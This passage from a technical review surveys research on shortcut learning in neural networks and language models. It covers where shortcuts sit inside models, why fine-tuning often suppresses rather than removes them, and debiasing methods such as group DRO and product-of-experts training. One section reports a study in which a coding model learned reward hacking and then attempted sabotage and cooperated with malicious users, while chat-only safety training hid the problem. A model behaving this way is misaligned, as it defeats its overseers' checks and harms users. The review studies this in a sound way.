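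The difference may also come from the tests rather than the geometry. The clean sentences have no prefix, so they don't test what a model does when "Speaker 1:" precedes a negative sentence. But the usual release of SST-2 is entirely in lower case, so if Singh used it, every clean sentence carried the capitalization cue for "positive". Llama's accuracy of 49.0% on those sentences is about what it would get by giving them all the same label.

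Singh also added a loss penalty on overlap between the two probe directions. Accuracy on the clean or balanced test rose for capitals and word overlap but not for the prefix, which Singh takes as support for the diagnostic. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, across two models and two tasks, and the paper doesn't explain why. In those runs the prefix's final cosine was below 0.01, far below the values in the table. The SST-2 probes were also trained on only 100 examples in a space of more than a thousand dimensions, so their directions are poorly determined. The diagnostic is worth testing, but I wouldn't use it to decide whether a shortcut needs fixing.

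### Where does a shortcut sit?

Another approach traces how the shortcut reaches the answer. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did this in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, using a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name into a few positive training reviews and another's into a few negative ones. Although these names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the name paired with the opposite label into a test review lowered accuracy by 33 points on average.

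To find the components responsible, they ran the model on a review with the shortcut name and on a copy with a random name. They replaced one component's output in the first run with its output from the second and measured how the two labels' scores changed. Three attention heads in the last two of GPT-2's twelve layers had the largest effect. From the final token, these heads attend to the actor's name and copy information that earlier layers, mainly the first, have added to its representation.

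GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at the name can't reflect anything later in the review. If a reviewer names a favourite actor and then mentions falling asleep during the film, the information at the name still favours "positive". Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a decision made before the model has processed the whole input. That slightly overstates the effect, since the heads act at the final token, where the rest of the review can still outweigh the name's contribution.

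This pathway carries much of the shortcut but not all of it. Transplanting it alone from the run with the negative actor into the run with a random name reproduced 57% of the accuracy lost on positive reviews and 69% of the accuracy gained on negative ones.

Switching off the heads reduced the average damage from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. Almost all of the remaining damage was to negative reviews with the "positive" actor, which still lost 11 points, while positive reviews with the "negative" actor lost less than one. The shortcut was at least strongly suppressed, but this doesn't establish that it was removed, and Eshuijs and colleagues caution that later heads can compensate for those switched off.

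A shortcut can also be much more spread out inside the model. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a 28-layer encoder that chooses among answer options, each with a name and a description. When they moved each name onto another option's description, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name rather than the description on 67% of 320 synthetic questions.

Laya reads each option's score at a marker token in front of it. When the researchers blocked attention from the markers to the names in layers 14 to 17 (counting from zero), the model followed the name on only 16% of the questions. With the names in their proper places, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking attention to the descriptions instead raised that share to 86%, so the two sources of evidence compete in the same layers.

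No small set of attention heads was responsible for the shortcut. Switching off the most important head changed the shortcut rate by about 9 points. On question types not used to rank the heads, switching off the top 20 lowered the rate only from 75% to 65%. Switching off the top 80 lowered it to 29%, but also cut normal accuracy to 42%.

A probe would have pointed to the wrong layers. It could read the name at the marker from the first layer, yet blocking attention to the names in the first eight layers changed the shortcut rate by less than one point. Khan and colleagues had also expected the early layers to matter most, and nine of the twelve predictions they wrote down beforehand failed. Deleting the probe's direction had no effect on the shortcut rate, but they draw no conclusion from this because it changed the scores even less than deleting a random direction did.

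In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) studied which layers of image classifiers learn the shortcut. They divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on images with the shortcut and the rest on clean images. If training one block on clean images lowers the final error, that block had been encoding the shortcut. If training only that block on images with the shortcut raises the error, it had been losing the intended feature.

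No single block explained the whole effect. Early blocks mostly encoded the shortcut, and late blocks mostly lost the intended feature. In most cases the blocks' separate contributions didn't add up to the total effect, which suggests that interactions between them matter. The pattern also varied with the dataset and the architecture, so it doesn't show which layers of a language model to repair.

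This result doesn't contradict the other two. Tsoy and Konstantinov measured where training on skewed data damages a network, whereas the text experiments traced the shortcut's path through a trained model. A few heads could carry a shortcut that depends on changes throughout the network.

It is harder to explain why the shortcut involves three heads in GPT-2 but dozens in Laya. The reason may be that the GPT-2 experiment planted one name per label, while Laya's shortcut covers many names and existed before fine-tuning. Laya also processes text in both directions, so its hidden states at a name can include information from later text. Because the experiments differ in all these ways, they can't show which difference matters, and Laya's result may not hold for autoregressive models.

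In both text experiments, the shortcut occupied a few tokens of its own, so the researchers could cut it off and leave the rest of the text readable. A shortcut based on the text's language has no separate tokens, so blocking attention to the Spanish words would also block the code. The intervention must instead target a direction within the hidden states, and finding the right one requires some Spanish prose or English code.

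## Does ordinary fine-tuning remove a shortcut or only hide it?

Most developers would repair a model by fine-tuning it on better data and checking whether its answers improve, rather than by editing its hidden states. In most of the experiments below, the answers change well before the internal mechanisms that produce them, and sometimes those mechanisms hardly change at all. The outcome depends on the learning rate, the length of training and probably whether the new data contradict the shortcut or merely leave it out.

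### Two timescales of forgetting

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed both changes using an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of those expands into another pair, and so on for four levels, which produces 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six possible expansions, which work as synonyms. No two symbols share an expansion, so every sequence has exactly one parse.

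The researchers trained small transformers on the full grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of each symbol's six expansions. They added no special penalty for the other three, which simply stopped appearing.

To measure output, they parsed sequences the model generated and counted how often a deleted rule appeared. To measure representation, they replaced one expansion in a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the hidden states before and after. If the model still represents the two expansions as equivalent, the hidden states should be nearly the same, because both versions should be continued in the same way. They also checked how well the model predicted an allowed continuation when the earlier text contained deleted rules.

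Before fine-tuning, about half of the rules in the model's output were ones the researchers later deleted. Fine-tuning quickly brought that share close to zero, starting with the lowest level of the grammar. But the hidden states still barely changed when a deleted synonym replaced a kept one, and the model could still use deleted rules in the context to predict what came next. Both abilities deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

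### Why one change is so much slower

Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to how the weights move. They used the optimiser Adam, which rescales updates so that a weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. Under a gradient that keeps pointing the same way, the steps add up, and the weight moves about ηt in t steps. If the direction varies randomly from batch to batch, most steps cancel and the distance grows only as η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance d is therefore

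t ≈ d/η under a steady gradient

t ≈ (d/η)² under random steps

Suppose the distance d is 0.01 and the learning rate η is 0.0001. A steady gradient covers the distance in 100 steps, while random steps take 10,000. Lowering the learning rate tenfold widens the gap to 1,000 steps versus 1,000,000.

Measurements at three learning rates (η) fit this account. The time until deleted rules disappeared from the output scaled as 1/η, and the time until the representations faded scaled as 1/η². This suggests that the fine-tuning data steadily train the model not to write the deleted rules but put no consistent pressure either way on its understanding of them, which fades through accumulated noise.

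A further experiment supports the explanation. Luo and colleagues changed the loss to ignore any wrong token to which the model already assigned a very low probability. The deleted rules then stopped becoming rarer in the output, but their representations faded on the same schedule as before. Continued pressure to make the rules rarer in the output therefore did not destroy the representations.

Weight decay can speed up the slow process. It shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ at every step, where λ is its strength, so it wears down the pretrained weights in about 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. When weight decay was faster than the noise, it set how quickly the representations faded. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values instead of towards zero delayed or prevented the fading. Neither method changed how quickly the output adapted. Developers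 who keep a model close to its original weights to protect its abilities may therefore protect unwanted ones too.

The theory of the fast change is less complete. Each level of the grammar took roughly √3 times as long to suppress as the level below it, where 3 is the number of expansions kept per symbol. Luo and colleagues derive this factor from the size of the first gradient step, assuming that the model's internal features stay fixed. But they also trained a linear approximation of the network, which does have fixed features, and its timing matched the real network's only at the lowest level.

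### Bringing the deleted rules back

In a single run, Luo and colleagues also took models from various points in fine-tuning and retrained them on the full grammar. If retraining began after the output had changed but before the representations faded, the model relearned the rules of the upper three levels much faster than a new network did. Most of this advantage disappeared once the representations had faded.

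The result was different at the lowest level, where a new network learned the rules within very few steps and the fine-tuned model took longer because it first had to undo the suppression. In the relearning test from the start of the report, slow relearning is therefore poor evidence that a habit was removed if the habit is easy to learn from scratch. A model that still has the machinery for such a habit can relearn it more slowly than a model that never had it.

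Suppression was fairly robust to prompting. When given the first half of a sequence written partly with deleted rules, the fine-tuned model still completed it almost entirely with kept rules. The deleted rules differed in this respect from the repetition loops described earlier.

### From grammar rules to French

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter model trained on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. French disappeared from the output well before step 100. After about step 100, the model's hidden states for French sentences became more similar to its hidden states for the same sentences with the words shuffled, which suggests that it was losing the ability to encode the meaning of French sentences. French context also became less useful for predicting English.

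When the researchers reintroduced French at step 100, the model recovered it almost immediately. When they reintroduced it at step 1,000 or later, the model took almost as long to recover French as a model that had only seen English took to learn it. The results were similar when they kept French and dropped English, and when they used Turkish instead of French.

In natural language, events followed the same order as in the grammar, but without the long delay. French began to fade internally after only about 100 steps. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate only in the grammar, so it is unclear whether noise also causes the fading here. English training may instead overwrite French systematically, because the two languages share weights. Weight decay is an unlikely cause, since at these settings it would need about 170,000 steps, and runs without it followed a similar course. The researchers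 found similar separations only in some cases in two Qwen2.5-Coder models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) fine-tuned to use one style of code formatting.

Deleted grammar rules are not shortcuts, because they never stood in for another property that determined the right answer. The fine-tuning data also contained no examples where using them to interpret the text would have caused an error. Balanced training data for a classifier, by contrast, includes Spanish prose and English code, so the loss rises whenever the classifier uses the language shortcut on those passages. This produces a steady gradient against the link from language to label, and the 1/η² schedule need not apply to that link.

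Here too, a change in output is weak evidence about what the model can still represent. Even the slow timescale describes how information fades, and a model can unlearn a shortcut without that happening.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, had already argued that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an existing ability. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to count letters in strings. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples involved counting a's and 0.1% involved counting b's. They then fine-tuned the models to count b's in strings that often or always had exactly one more b than a. A model can answer correctly on such strings by counting the a's and adding one.

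This is a shortcut in the strict sense, and the models learned it. They did well on new strings with the same pattern and badly on strings without it. When fine-tuning used a low learning rate, pruning just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count a's and damaged performance on the new task. A probe could still read the number of a's from the hidden states. The models did learn to count b's properly when counting b's had been common in the original training and the pattern in the fine-tuning data had exceptions.

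In this experiment, fine-tuning added a shortcut instead of correcting one. A shortcut learned during fine-tuning may therefore be only a thin layer over the model's older abilities, and fairly easy to remove. If the model learned the shortcut in pretraining, the shortcut could itself be one of those older abilities, and the correction could be the thin layer on top.

Jain and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned models to count a's. Models that had rarely seen b's in their original training recovered fully after about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had only learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The difference is modest but supports the wrapper account. Models that had often counted b's from the start recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps.

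They found something similar in models that write short children's stories. They tried several ways of fine-tuning these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Most of the methods had not worked well to begin with, since up to 69% of the stories still contained a twist before retraining. The fairest comparison uses the one method, which added randomisation to the filtering of the data, that brought twists down to the level of a model that had never been trained on them. The figures are percentages of stories with a twist, as judged by another language model:

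| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, one learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Twists suppressed, another learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The models with suppressed twists started at the same level as the control but relearned faster, so they had kept something that helped them relearn. The learning rate also mattered in the counting experiments. Fine-tuning at a tenth of the pretraining rate changed the models more than fine-tuning at a hundredth, and in some settings it made the old count harder to read.

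### Why clean data can leave a shortcut in place

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested whether fine-tuning on data without a shortcut stops image classifiers from relying on it. They added a small box to most training images and set its position by the object's class, so a network could classify those images from the box alone. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 images without boxes.

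These are the accuracies, in percent, of networks originally trained with boxes in 90% of the images. For the last column, the researchers replaced the picture with one from another class but left the box where it was, so a high score means the network relied on the box.

| Fine-tuning | No box | Box in the matching place | Box in a random place | Picture replaced, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
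| Ordinary, low learning rate | 64.7 | 97.9 | 15.3 | 90.7 |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| Connectivity-based | 67.9 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 13.1 |

The three networks perform about equally well on images without boxes, but the one fine-tuned at the low learning rate still follows the box in almost every image that has one.

The toy model from earlier in the report suggests why. On balanced data, the shortcut's weight decayed, though slowly, because the shortcut was present and produced errors. If the shortcut is absent from every example, its weight receives no gradient and stays at 1. Clean data therefore train the network to work without the box, while balanced data (the subject of the next section) also penalise it for using the box. In a real network, the weights that detect the box also have other functions, so fine-tuning on clean images may disturb the shortcut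 somewhat, as it did at the medium learning rate.

Lubana and colleagues describe the failure in terms of linear mode connectivity. Two networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights. At low and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually remained connected to the original and used the same features. The researchers conjecture that if two trained networks are not connected in this way, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordered neurons, they must rely on different features. They prove this only for a simplified case, and connected networks may still rely on different features.

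Ordinary fine-tuning did change the features when the learning rate was high, but a high rate risks destroying much of what the network learned in pretraining. It also changed them when box and class were perfectly correlated in the original data. Those networks had learned nothing useful about the objects themselves, so they had to learn about them during fine-tuning.

The "connectivity-based" method in the table is designed to break the connection. It trains on clean images but also raises the loss on boxed images at points between the old and new weights, which pushes the network away from its old solution. A further term makes the average hidden state for each class similar with and without boxes. The method worked well here but less well on a harder dataset with 100 classes. When 90% of the training images in that dataset had boxes, the repaired network still followed the box 46% of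 the time after the picture was replaced. The method also needs examples with and without the shortcut, so someone must identify the shortcut first.

### Evidence from larger models

The networks in these studies were small. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues found suppression in the larger Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), though they studied facts instead of shortcuts. They taught the models facts about invented authors, then trained them to answer "I don't know" when asked about a few of those authors. When both rounds of training were in English, Qwen's score on English questions about those few authors fell from 93 to about 3.

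Unlearning changed the later layers most and left the earlier ones largely intact. The researchers steered the model as it answered, using the difference between its hidden states before and after unlearning. This recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma without further training. Their main training objective may have encouraged this outcome, because it rewards the model for refusing instead of stating the fact, and the model can learn to refuse without losing the fact.

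### Can skewed data displace a shortcut?

A study from July 2026, *When Data Imbalance Helps*, seems to point the other way, because some of its models abandoned a shortcut while still training on the skewed data that had taught it. Small transformers had to determine whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. The researchers varied the share of consistent examples and counted how many of 30 runs got every one of 2,048 conflicting test examples right at some checkpoint:

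| Consistent examples in training | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

At 90%, the larger models typically learned the shortcut first and the true rule later, in some runs only after more than 10,000 passes through the data. By the end, models that had learned the true rule put 22% of their attention on the largest number, close to the 20% that an even split over five numbers would give. Models that had not learned it put 62% there.

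The researchers attribute this to saturation. They estimate that when 90% of the examples are consistent, each conflicting example eventually produces at least nine times as much gradient as a consistent one. A model that can use only the shortcut minimizes its loss by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. The slope of the loss is then 0.1 on a consistent example and 0.9 on a conflicting one, which gives the ninefold ratio.

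But there are also nine times as many consistent examples. The total push for the shortcut is 0.9 × 0.1 and the total push against it is 0.1 × 0.9, so the two cancel. A stuck model should therefore have a ratio of 9 to 1. In the study, one-layer, one-head models stuck on the shortcut ended with a ratio of 8.8 at 90% and 2.4 at 70%, where this calculation gives 9 and 2.3, and the two gradients pointed in almost opposite directions. The larger models ended with a higher average ratio, 16.8 at 90%, but by then most of them had reached the true rule, so the higher ratio may be a result of reaching it rather than the cause.

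Another possible explanation is that skewed data help the model learn to tell odd from even. Whether the largest number is odd is one of the five facts needed to work out whether the sum is odd. In the 50% data, no single number helps to predict the label, so the model has little early signal to learn from. In skewed data, the largest number does help, and the model may learn to tell whether it is odd and then extend the skill to the others. This would fit the results from a version of the task with three labels, in which two-layer, two-head models succeeded in at least 90% of runs when the shortcut was right either more or less often than chance, and in none when it was right exactly as often as chance. The Spanish shortcut might not help in the same way, because a text's language is not part of working out whether it is code, whereas both shortcuts in the study are part of working out the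 correct answer.

The failure at 50% is also only weak evidence against balanced data. The larger models failed to learn the task, rather than learning a strong shortcut, and when the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, all ten runs succeeded at 50%. A second layer does not always help, either. In another three-label version, one-layer models reached 50%, more than any two-layer model.

With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 larger models reached the true rule at 90%, but 15 of them later fell back to nearly pure shortcut behaviour. The other six kept the rule. The shortcut returned without any change in the data, so a perfect score in those 15 runs did not mean the shortcut had been removed.

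All of these models were trained from scratch on the same skewed data throughout, so the study doesn't test whether fine-tuning can displace an established shortcut. Its causal account is also untested, because the researchers tracked gradients and attention during training but left direct interventions on the proposed mechanism to future work.

### Corrected in chat, persistent in agentic tasks

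A correction can also hold in one setting and fail in another. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its output, on real coding tasks whose scoring had loopholes. The model learned to exploit the loopholes, which is called reward hacking. It then began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious users.

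The researchers then gave the model standard safety training on chat-like prompts. It behaved well in chat-like tests afterwards, but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model works through a job step by step with tools. Anyone who had tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had fixed it. The wider misbehaviour that persisted grew out of the shortcut but is not quite the same as the shortcut itself. Safety training on more varied prompts was effective, as was preventing the reward hacking. Inoculation prompting also worked, and is covered in the section on working without balanced data.

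## Which changes to the data or the loss remove shortcuts?

Fine-tuning on data that leave out a shortcut can fail to remove it from the model, so a repair has to penalize its use. Developers can add examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, give more weight to such examples already in the data, or change the loss so that the shortcut no longer helps. Several of these methods make models much more accurate on such examples. But the tests rarely measure anything besides accuracy, so it is mostly unknown whether the methods remove the shortcut or only suppress it.

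### Balanced data

The most direct repair is to fine-tune the model on balanced data, in which examples that conflict with the shortcut are as common as examples consistent with it. The developer has to know what the shortcut is, label it in every example and find enough conflicting examples. If only 5% of the examples conflict, balancing the data by discarding consistent ones leaves 10% of it.

Balanced data make the shortcut's term λ(s) zero in the log-odds formula from the start of the report, so the best-fitting model does not use the shortcut.

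Matton and colleagues provide good evidence that this can repair an autoregressive model. On the mathematics test in which the user's opinion is usually wrong, it raised their six models' AUROC from 0.113 to 0.688 when the loss covered every token, and to 0.791 when it covered only the label. These scores don't show whether the shortcut was removed or only suppressed.

Skewed data are sometimes easier to learn from than balanced data. In the odd-or-even task of the previous section, some small transformers found the true rule more often when they trained on skewed data.

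### Counterfactual edits

In counterfactual data augmentation, a developer copies each training example, changes the shortcut in the copy but keeps the label, and trains the model on both versions. For example, if the model uses Spanish as a shortcut for identifying code, each passage of Spanish code gets an English copy that is also labelled "code". Unlike reweighting, this can work even if the original data contain no examples that conflict with the shortcut. Zmigrod and colleagues used it against gender stereotypes in 2019.

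The method depends on edits that change only the shortcut. A simple rule can replace "I think this solution is correct" with its opposite. Changing the gender in a biography is harder. Matton and colleagues used a language model to do it, but they used the edits to correct answers at inference time rather than for training. Changing the subject of a review would require rewriting most of it.

Edits can also create a new shortcut. Suppose that all the original code is Spanish, all the original prose is English, and edited passages have a recognisable style:

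| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | code | prose |
| Edited passage | prose | code |

Language alone no longer predicts the label, but language and editing style together still predict it perfectly. The difference in style would be harder to exploit if the editor wrote both versions of each passage, including the one in the original language.

Editing is slow as well. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested RAZOR, a related method that uses a language model to rewrite biased training text. RAZOR took more than 600 milliseconds per training example, compared with 11 for ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa, an encoder. It changed accuracy on less biased test data by between −0.8 and +1.8 points across three encoders and two datasets. This result is weak, but RAZOR targets individual words, while the test concerned the subjects of reviews.

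### Worst-group training

Rare conflicting examples have little influence on an average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues developed for neural networks in 2019, minimizes the loss of the worst-off group instead. Each group combines a label with a shortcut value, so the running example has four: Spanish code, English code, Spanish prose and English prose. Ordinary training solves

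min over θ of E_P [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

and group DRO solves

min over θ of max over g of E_{P_g} [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ for the loss, P for the whole training distribution and P_g for the distribution within group g. *RobustDebias* (2026), which applies the idea to social bias in language models, takes the maximum over mixtures of groups. If every mixture is allowed, this maximum equals the largest single-group loss, because a mixture's loss is an average of its groups' losses and so can't exceed the largest.

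Suppose that language and subject indicate the same label in 95% of the examples and conflict in the rest. One classifier uses only language and gives its answer a probability of 0.95. Another uses only the subject and gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on every passage. The language classifier has the lower average loss, 0.199 against 0.223, so ordinary training favors it. On the conflicting examples, however, its loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.0, while the subject classifier's is still 0.223. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, so it favors the subject classifier.

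The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it measures each group's loss, raises the weights of the groups with high losses, and updates the model to reduce the weighted sum of the losses. The developer therefore needs a shortcut label for every training example and at least some conflicting examples.

The method can fail in large networks because they can memorise the few examples that conflict with the shortcut and still use it for new ones, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes. Once the network has memorised those examples, every group's loss is close to zero, so weighting the groups has little effect. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), Sagawa and colleagues got good worst-group results when strong regularisation kept the training losses from vanishing. A 2021 variant also weights individual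 examples within each group, in case the labelled groups don't match the real shortcuts.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a small test of group DRO on an autoregressive model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model solved 33.9% of the worst group's problems on the first attempt after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 39.6% after training with the best version of group DRO. The problems were grouped by difficulty rather than by a shortcut, so the result shows that group DRO can help a language model's weakest group but doesn't test unlearning.

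### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting freezes a trained network and fits a new final layer on balanced data. It takes little compute and needs shortcut labels only for the balanced set. A language model's final layer scores every token in the vocabulary, so a developer would probably train a separate classifier on the last hidden state instead.

The new layer can only use features that the frozen layers already compute, so it might help a model that represents both language and subject but relies on language. A path-star model that never learned to work backwards from the goal could not benefit, because none of its hidden states would contain the answer.

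The evidence comes from image classifiers. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network must classify a car as urban or country. The background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the car's type in 95% of the training images. When neither matched, an ordinary network's accuracy was 69 points lower than on images distributed as in training. Retraining the last layer with labels for both shortcuts reduced the drop to 45 points, and training the whole network with group DRO reduced it to 16. Much of the problem therefore lay below the last layer, or in features that a new last layer could not separate.

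Accuracy is the only test here, but the result of probing the frozen layers follows from the method's design. Those layers don't change, so a probe would detect the shortcut in them exactly as well as before. Putting back the old final layer would also restore the old behaviour.

### Training beside a shortcut-only model

In product-of-experts training, a companion model learns to predict the label from the shortcut alone. To train the main model, the developer freezes the companion, adds the two models' log-probabilities for each label, normalises the result and computes the loss on this combined prediction. After training, the developer discards the companion. In a 2019 paper on unlearning dataset bias, He, Zha and Wang used this approach.

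With two labels, adding log-probabilities means adding log-odds. Let m(x) be the main model's log-odds for "positive", b(x) the companion's, and c(x) the log-odds given the content alone. If the combined prediction fits the training distribution, the log-odds formula gives

m(x) + b(x) = c(x) + λ(s)

and therefore

m(x) = c(x) + λ(s) − b(x)

The main model learns c(x), the answer based on content alone, exactly when b(x) = λ(s) for every input, meaning the companion has learned only the shortcut term. A perfect classifier that sees only the shortcut satisfies this if the two labels are equally common. Otherwise, its log-odds also include the constant ln [P(positive) / P(negative)]. The main model is then off by that constant, which shifts its decision threshold but doesn't change how it ranks examples.

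In the earlier mathematics example, the content made a solution 70% likely to be correct, and the user's remark "I think this solution is incorrect" had a λ of −2.94. Here is what the main model would learn from different companions:

| What the companion has learned | Companion's log-odds | Main model's log-odds | Main model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut term exactly | −2.94 | 0.85 | 70% |
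| Half of the shortcut term | −1.47 | −0.62 | 35% |
| An exaggerated shortcut term | −4.00 | 1.90 | 87% |
| The shortcut term and some content | −2.44 | 0.35 | 59% |

A companion model that is too weak leaves part of the shortcut in the main model, and an overconfident one causes the main model to learn the opposite shortcut. If the companion also learns some of the content, the main model loses that content.

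Product-of-experts training shifts the gradient towards examples that conflict with the shortcut. When the main model is still neutral, the combined prediction of the main model and its companion gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on a consistent example and 0.05 on a conflicting one. The slopes of the loss are then 0.05 and 0.95, so a conflicting example contributes 19 times as much to the gradient. There are 19 times as many consistent examples, so the two groups contribute equally in total. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes the method as down-weighting examples according to the companion's confidence, and notes that the second model slows training. If every example is consistent with the shortcut, the companion alone fits them all and the main model receives almost no gradient.

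Sample reweighting uses the companion more simply. It multiplies each example's loss by 1 − p, where p is the companion's probability for the right label. With two labels and a perfect companion, this balances the data exactly. If a share r of the examples with some shortcut value are positive, each positive gets a weight of 1 − r and each negative a weight of r. Both labels then have the same total weight, proportional to r(1 − r), so the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

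*MiMu* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compiles results for both methods on BERT. The companion models used hand-built features that measured how many words two sentences share. HANS tests whether a model wrongly infers one sentence from another because they share words, and random guessing scores 50%. PAWS contains pairs of similarly worded questions, only some of which mean the same thing. All figures are percentages.

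| Training | Ordinary test accuracy (MNLI) | HANS accuracy | PAWS: true duplicates called duplicates | PAWS: other pairs called duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.4 | 61.5 | 85.2 | 76.8 |
| Sample reweighting | 81.2 | 69.2 | 89.2 | 49.4 |
| Product of experts | 81.0 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 50.1 |

Ordinary BERT labeled nearly every pair in PAWS a duplicate. Reweighting made it much better at telling duplicates from non-duplicates. Product-of-experts training helped less, because the model also labeled more of the true duplicates as non-duplicates. These tests measured the accuracy of an encoder, but the derivation doesn't rule out using the method on an autoregressive model that outputs the label as its next token.

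It is hard to know whether a companion model has learned only the shortcut. *DBR* (2025) builds one automatically by training a single-layer network on the words most suspected of being shortcuts, for one pass over 1,000 to 3,000 examples. *DBR* cites the companion's high accuracy on ordinary test data as evidence that it captures shortcuts, but that accuracy only shows that the words predict the label. In a film review, "dreadful" predicts a negative label for the right reason, and a companion that learned it would take useful evidence away from the main model.

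### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO

Training language models to follow instructions, usually done after pretraining, can introduce shortcuts. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, tested T5-XXL on HANS, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. T5-XXL was right 69.5% of the time and did no worse on pairs where the second sentence didn't follow than on pairs where it did. Flan-T5-XXL, its instruction-tuned version, was right 72.6% of the time overall but did 55 points worse when the second sentence didn't follow.

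The training method might affect how readily a model learns shortcuts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single answers marked desirable or undesirable. It makes desirable answers more probable and undesirable ones less probable, using a loss function based on how people weigh gains and losses.

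Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues compared the three on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025). They planted a misleading pattern in 10% or 90% of the training data and tested the models on broader data. The table gives the percent accuracy, averaged over the three models, first for 10% and then for 90%.

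| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: good solutions contain certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a passage: good answers contain certain words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a passage: good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
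| Questions on a passage: answers come from its last 70% | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a passage: the chosen reply is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Writing: only a tiny vocabulary appears | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |
| Writing: short sentences with a fixed last word | 0 → 0 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Writing: a banned word and a fixed last word | 0 → 0 | 11.9 → 13.3 | 0.2 → 0.6 |

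DPO and KTO did best in mathematics, and SFT did best on questions about a passage, except when 90% of the chosen replies were "no answer". All three methods largely failed at the last two writing tasks. DPO's 13.3% average comes mostly from the smallest model, which scored 31.7%, while the middle-sized model scored 8.3% and the largest scored zero.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods can be relatively robust in mathematics and that SFT is stronger in tasks with a lot of context. But most of the gaps between methods already exist at 10%, so they are weak evidence of how each method responds to a misleading pattern. The change from 10% to 90% is better evidence, and it is under three points for every method when the pattern is only that good answers contain certain words or a date. That small change doesn't show that the models ignored the pattern, because a model could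 learn to put "in" or "number" into every solution and still get the right result.

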